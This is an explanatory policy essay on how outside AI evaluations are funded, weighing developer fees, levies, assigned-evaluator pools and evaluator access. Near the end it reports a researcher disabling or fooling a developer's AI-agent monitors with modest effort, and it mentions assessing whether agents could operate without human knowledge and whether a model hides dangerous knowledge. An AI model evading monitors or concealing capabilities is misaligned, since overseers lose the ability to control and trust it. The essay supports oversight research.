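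More time helps with some of this, because evaluators can make a suspicious test more realistic and try again. But repeating a poor test doesn't make it a good one. According to the AI Security Institute, an international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on good testing practice only in 2026, and its members were still discussing how to evaluate AI agents.

Evaluators can do much of the work on better tests before a new model arrives. They can use models already on sale to build tasks, check the scoring and find software faults, then use their limited time with the new model to run the tests and investigate surprises. They would need steady work between releases, but a developer that hires them for a single week may not pay for the preparation.

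## Developer money for AI evaluations

Evaluators need money to prepare tests between releases and to keep the people who know how to run them. Donors, governments and investors provide much of it, and some evaluators also charge the developers whose models they test.

### Who pays now

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. According to METR, most of its money comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But developers let it run their models for free, and it uses a significant number of tokens this way. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

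Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investment from organisations whose models it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation.

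Apollo was initially funded by charitable money, including a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, because it expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. According to Apollo Research (2026), investors are funding a new business that makes software for monitoring AI agents, while philanthropy still helps pay for policy work and some research.

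Apollo's software business could create a second conflict of interest. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies that lead in building or using AI agents, and some of them may be developers it also evaluates. A developer could cancel its software contract after a harsh report, even if it had already paid a fixed fee for the evaluation. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. This should help more against pressure from investors than from customers.

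The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded and has more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was £66 million for 2025/26, and the government's science and technology department planned to provide £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, this would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

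The institute's US counterpart, CAISI, has a less certain future. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. Congress would still have to approve the spending separately.

### The case for charging developers

The argument for using developers' money has four premises:

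1. Thorough testing is becoming more expensive.
2. Governments and donors will not provide enough money for it.
3. Developers can afford to pay.
4. Evaluators would use the extra money to test models in more depth.

If all four are true, charging developers would make evaluations deeper.

Testing costs seem to be rising, especially for hacking. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, more than Open Philanthropy's entire grant to Apollo. One leading AI company suggested that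 its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, which would be cheaper but might lead the model to attack real systems.

Staff are expensive too. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to understand increasingly complex arguments about how developers trained their models and made them safe. It therefore needs people who might otherwise work for those developers, and has to match what the developers would pay them. Other costs may fall as evaluators share their tools. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and at least one government unit can use it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

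It is less clear that public and charitable money is short. The $71 million in commitments to METR is close to a year of the AI Security Institute's planned budget, though it may have to last longer. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has also raised over $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. So the best-known organisations can raise a lot of money without charging developers. But a small group specialising in, say, biological risks might not be able to do the same, and donors might not stay interested for ten years.

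Large developers can afford to pay for evaluations. A $5 million evaluation would cost 1% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year, but it could be a serious burden for a start-up with almost no sales.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The FDA had over $400 million in unspent drug fees at the end of fiscal 2025 because it couldn't hire enough people. Evaluators might also spend much of the new money matching the salaries developers pay. Still, METR used donations to hire researchers and to turn some contractors into full-time staff. Its assessment of risks inside four AI companies in early 2026 drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. The same staff could presumably have done this work with money from developers, as long as the developers had no control over it.

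### The case against

Critics worry about who controls the money. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides how much access to give it.
2. A worrying report could delay a release or damage the developer's reputation.
3. The evaluator needs more contracts, or more access, in future.
4. Outsiders cannot easily tell a gentle evaluation from a thorough one.

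The evaluator would then have a reason to test less closely or to soften its findings, even if the developer never asked it to.

Apollo's refusal of pay that depends on the outcome removes the most obvious form of this pressure, but not the pressure from repeat business. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million per model and expects the same developer to release four more. If a harsh report cuts its chance of winning each contract from 90% to 60%, the expected loss is

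4 × (0.9 − 0.6) × $1 million = $1.2 million,

which is more than it earned for the report.

An evaluator can face similar pressure without taking any money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR admits that it needed good relations with these companies and that this affected how it designed the process. Any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

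The companies could also remove confidential information about themselves, and METR set a relatively high bar for objecting. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor particularly relevant to its conclusions, as many careful researchers would, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies' option to withdraw quietly is more worrying, because the company with the worst results has the most reason to use it.

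METR stands by its conclusions. It also obtained better terms than before. Under earlier agreements, some companies had the right to approve what METR published, but none had that right over this public report. So an evaluator with its own money and a good reputation can bargain for more independence, though it still needs the companies to give it access.

Reputation also gives paid evaluators some protection. A developer gains little from a favourable report if nobody trusts the evaluator, and the developer may want to know about a danger before release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 when it had too little time, although a reassuring one would probably have pleased the developer more. But reputation mostly protects against mistakes that someone later discovers. People may never learn that an evaluator skipped a difficult test if the model causes no visible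 harm.

### Four ways to bring in developers' money

The two arguments are often about different arrangements. Developers can help fund evaluations without choosing who evaluates them, and an evaluator can depend on developers even if it takes no money from them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What a harsh report could cost the evaluator | Does it pay for staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Developer | Future contracts and access | Yes |
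| Free access and credits | Developer | Future access and credits | No |
| Compulsory levy for a public evaluator | Government | Access, if testing is voluntary | Yes |
| Pool that assigns evaluators | Whoever runs the pool | Very little, if access is compulsory | Yes |

**Direct contracts** bring in money quickly and let a developer hire the specialists it needs. They are least troubling when the developer wants extra help, which the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes from checking a developer's safety claims or testing those claims with independent methods. If a company hires virologists to help write a biology test, the public has less need to rely on their independence than if the company then cites their report as evidence that the model is safe.

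Congress could make direct contracts compulsory. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier. A verifier that risks losing its licence has a reason to be honest, but auditors in Gujarat faced the same risk and still invented readings for the factories that hired them. A long contract that the developer couldn't cancel over a bad finding would probably help more, since the evaluator could report several times before having to win the work again.

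**Free access and credits** avoid a direct payment from the developer, and an evaluator needs some way to run the model anyway. But credits can't pay salaries, and a developer can withdraw them. They can also be large compared with public funding. The UK government has committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits. The lab's announced purpose is not to evaluate those companies' models, so the conflict of interest isn't the same, but a public body could come to depend on developers in this way even if taxpayers paid all its staff.

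**A compulsory levy** removes the developer's power to reward a lenient evaluator with repeat business. New York will introduce one under its amended RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) requires large developers to pay pro rata shares of the full cost of administering it. A developer that does not pay on time faces a penalty equal to the amount it owes, and no large developer may operate an advanced model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share.

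The charge applies to companies with at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the money will fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will monitor compliance and can write rules.

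New York's levy goes more toward overseeing developers' reporting than toward testing. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by disclosing that they were only slightly involved. False statements carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the disclosures should be reasonably honest. But the levy won't make the evaluations behind them deeper.

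The levy provision also doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. The choice matters because very few companies will pay. Suppose a public testing office cost $100 million a year, roughly what Khan estimates a House discussion draft would provide for CAISI. Five developers paying equal shares would owe $20 million each, and if one left the market, the other four would owe $25 million each. A milder report wouldn't reduce any developer's bill, but all five would save money if they persuaded legislators to keep the office small, and five companies can coordinate more easily than a whole drug industry.

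New York's scheme also faces a legal risk. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT thinks New York's could be a prime target. If a court struck down the whole law, the office would lose its funding as well as its powers.

**A pool that assigns evaluators** would address the conflict of interest most directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an agency would choose each model's evaluator and pay the evaluator a set fee. The Gujarat reform was based on this arrangement and also sent engineers to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements.

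Repeat checks suit AI models well, because a second team can run the same automated test within days. The team would need access to the exact version of the model and the original instructions, and would have to run the test several times because a model's answers vary. These checks could catch an evaluator that reported tests it never ran, but they would be less useful for judging whether it had chosen the right tests.

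The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. If only two groups can test for a particular biological danger, assigning one at random leaves little choice, and the other may be busy when the agency wants a repeat check. The pool could pay groups a retainer between releases, which would also give new groups a reason to form.

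Developers may object to an assigned evaluator that also works for their competitors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could inadvertently carry knowledge from one company to another, though they think legal and technical safeguards can manage this. An agency could let a developer reject an evaluator over a specific conflict of interest, but each rejection would give the developer a little of the control over who evaluates it that the pool was meant to remove.

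### Which tests public bodies should run

A government can pay for different evaluations in different ways. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries to decide which AI evaluations governments should run themselves. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the most important safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. A private market under public oversight could handle reviews of a company's governance and security, and tests in which the evaluator only prompts the model and reads its answers.

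They base this division on how dangerous the models could be, how sensitive the information is and how hard it is to verify a developer's claims. A private firm can check whether a company followed its own security procedures, much as firms do in other industries. A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon is harder to delegate to a private firm, because the evaluator might need secret government information to design it and could do serious harm by leaking the results.

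The main difficulty is hiring enough staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues think that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as it does for nuclear safety. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, who also do research. A levy could pay for more, but if the government couldn't recruit them, making it solely responsible for the hardest tests might reduce the number carried out. Public employees can also face political pressure, as FDA reviewers reported during the priority voucher programme. For both reasons, it would be sensible to let private evaluators repeat some of the less sensitive government tests.

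Any of these schemes would need to specify what the money buys. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Without such levels, one developer could pay for a week of prompting and another for months of inspection, and both could advertise an independent audit. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies but does not conduct audits itself.

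### A fee with a speed goal

In 1992 drug companies accepted user fees in return for faster decisions, because they couldn't sell a drug until the FDA approved it. An AI developer has much less reason to accept such fees if it can release its model without waiting for the evaluator. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI no power to block a release, so a developer that paid for more CAISI staff would mainly be raising the chance of unwelcome findings before launch. Developers would have more reason to pay for faster reviews under the MONITOR Act, because they would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

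A fee tied to a speed goal would give the evaluator steadier income and give its managers a reason to hire before the work arrived. It would also let developers plan their launches. If the fees paid for new staff, as the drug fees did, the evaluator might be able to do more tests in less time.

The speed goal could also undo some of this benefit. Because the goal is measured in days, a manager who is behind schedule can meet it by dropping a test that nobody outside the organisation knew about. If developers also negotiated the goals every few years, as drug companies do, they would regain some of the influence that a compulsory fee takes away. With only a few developers paying, each would have considerable influence over the negotiations.

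It would be safer to attach the fee to goals that measure depth. For example, another team could repeat a random sample of important tests and publish how often the results agreed. This would be a better goal than the share of planned tests completed, which an evaluator could raise by planning fewer tests. Developers could also have goals, such as providing the release version and all the necessary documents by an agreed date, and pay a higher fee if they were late. The FDA's device agreements already make companies share responsibility for total review time.

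### What money cannot buy

If a developer gave an evaluator credits for 30 billion tokens but limited use to 300 million a day, the evaluator could use only 3 billion, a tenth of the credits, in a ten-day test. Doubling the daily limit would let it run twice as many attempts in that time, but any extra credits would go unused.

The kind of access matters as well as the amount. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels. Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and see the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the internal workings fully and train the model further. If a model keeps failing a test of dangerous knowledge, an evaluator who can retrain it on a few examples may find that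 it had the knowledge all along, which hiring ten more people to write prompts might never reveal.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator could leak commercial secrets, and someone who learned exactly how a model's safeguards work could help criminals get around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually manage these risks with tools that let evaluators study a model without copying it, plus legal agreements and security checks like those in other industries. These measures take staff time, which developers could reasonably count as part of their contribution.

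METR's work at Anthropic in early 2026 suggests how much access can add. One METR researcher spent three weeks with internal access, testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities and could disable or fool existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same. Three weeks of one person's salary is small compared with the price of a few unpublished software flaws, but no budget would have produced these findings if Anthropic had refused access.

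In posts from September 2026, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators who work inside the developer with the same access as its employees. It pointed out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. However, an evaluator who works among a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them, and would be in an even weaker position if the company also paid the evaluator's salary. A levy could fund the salary instead, but the law would also have to require developers to grant evaluators this access.
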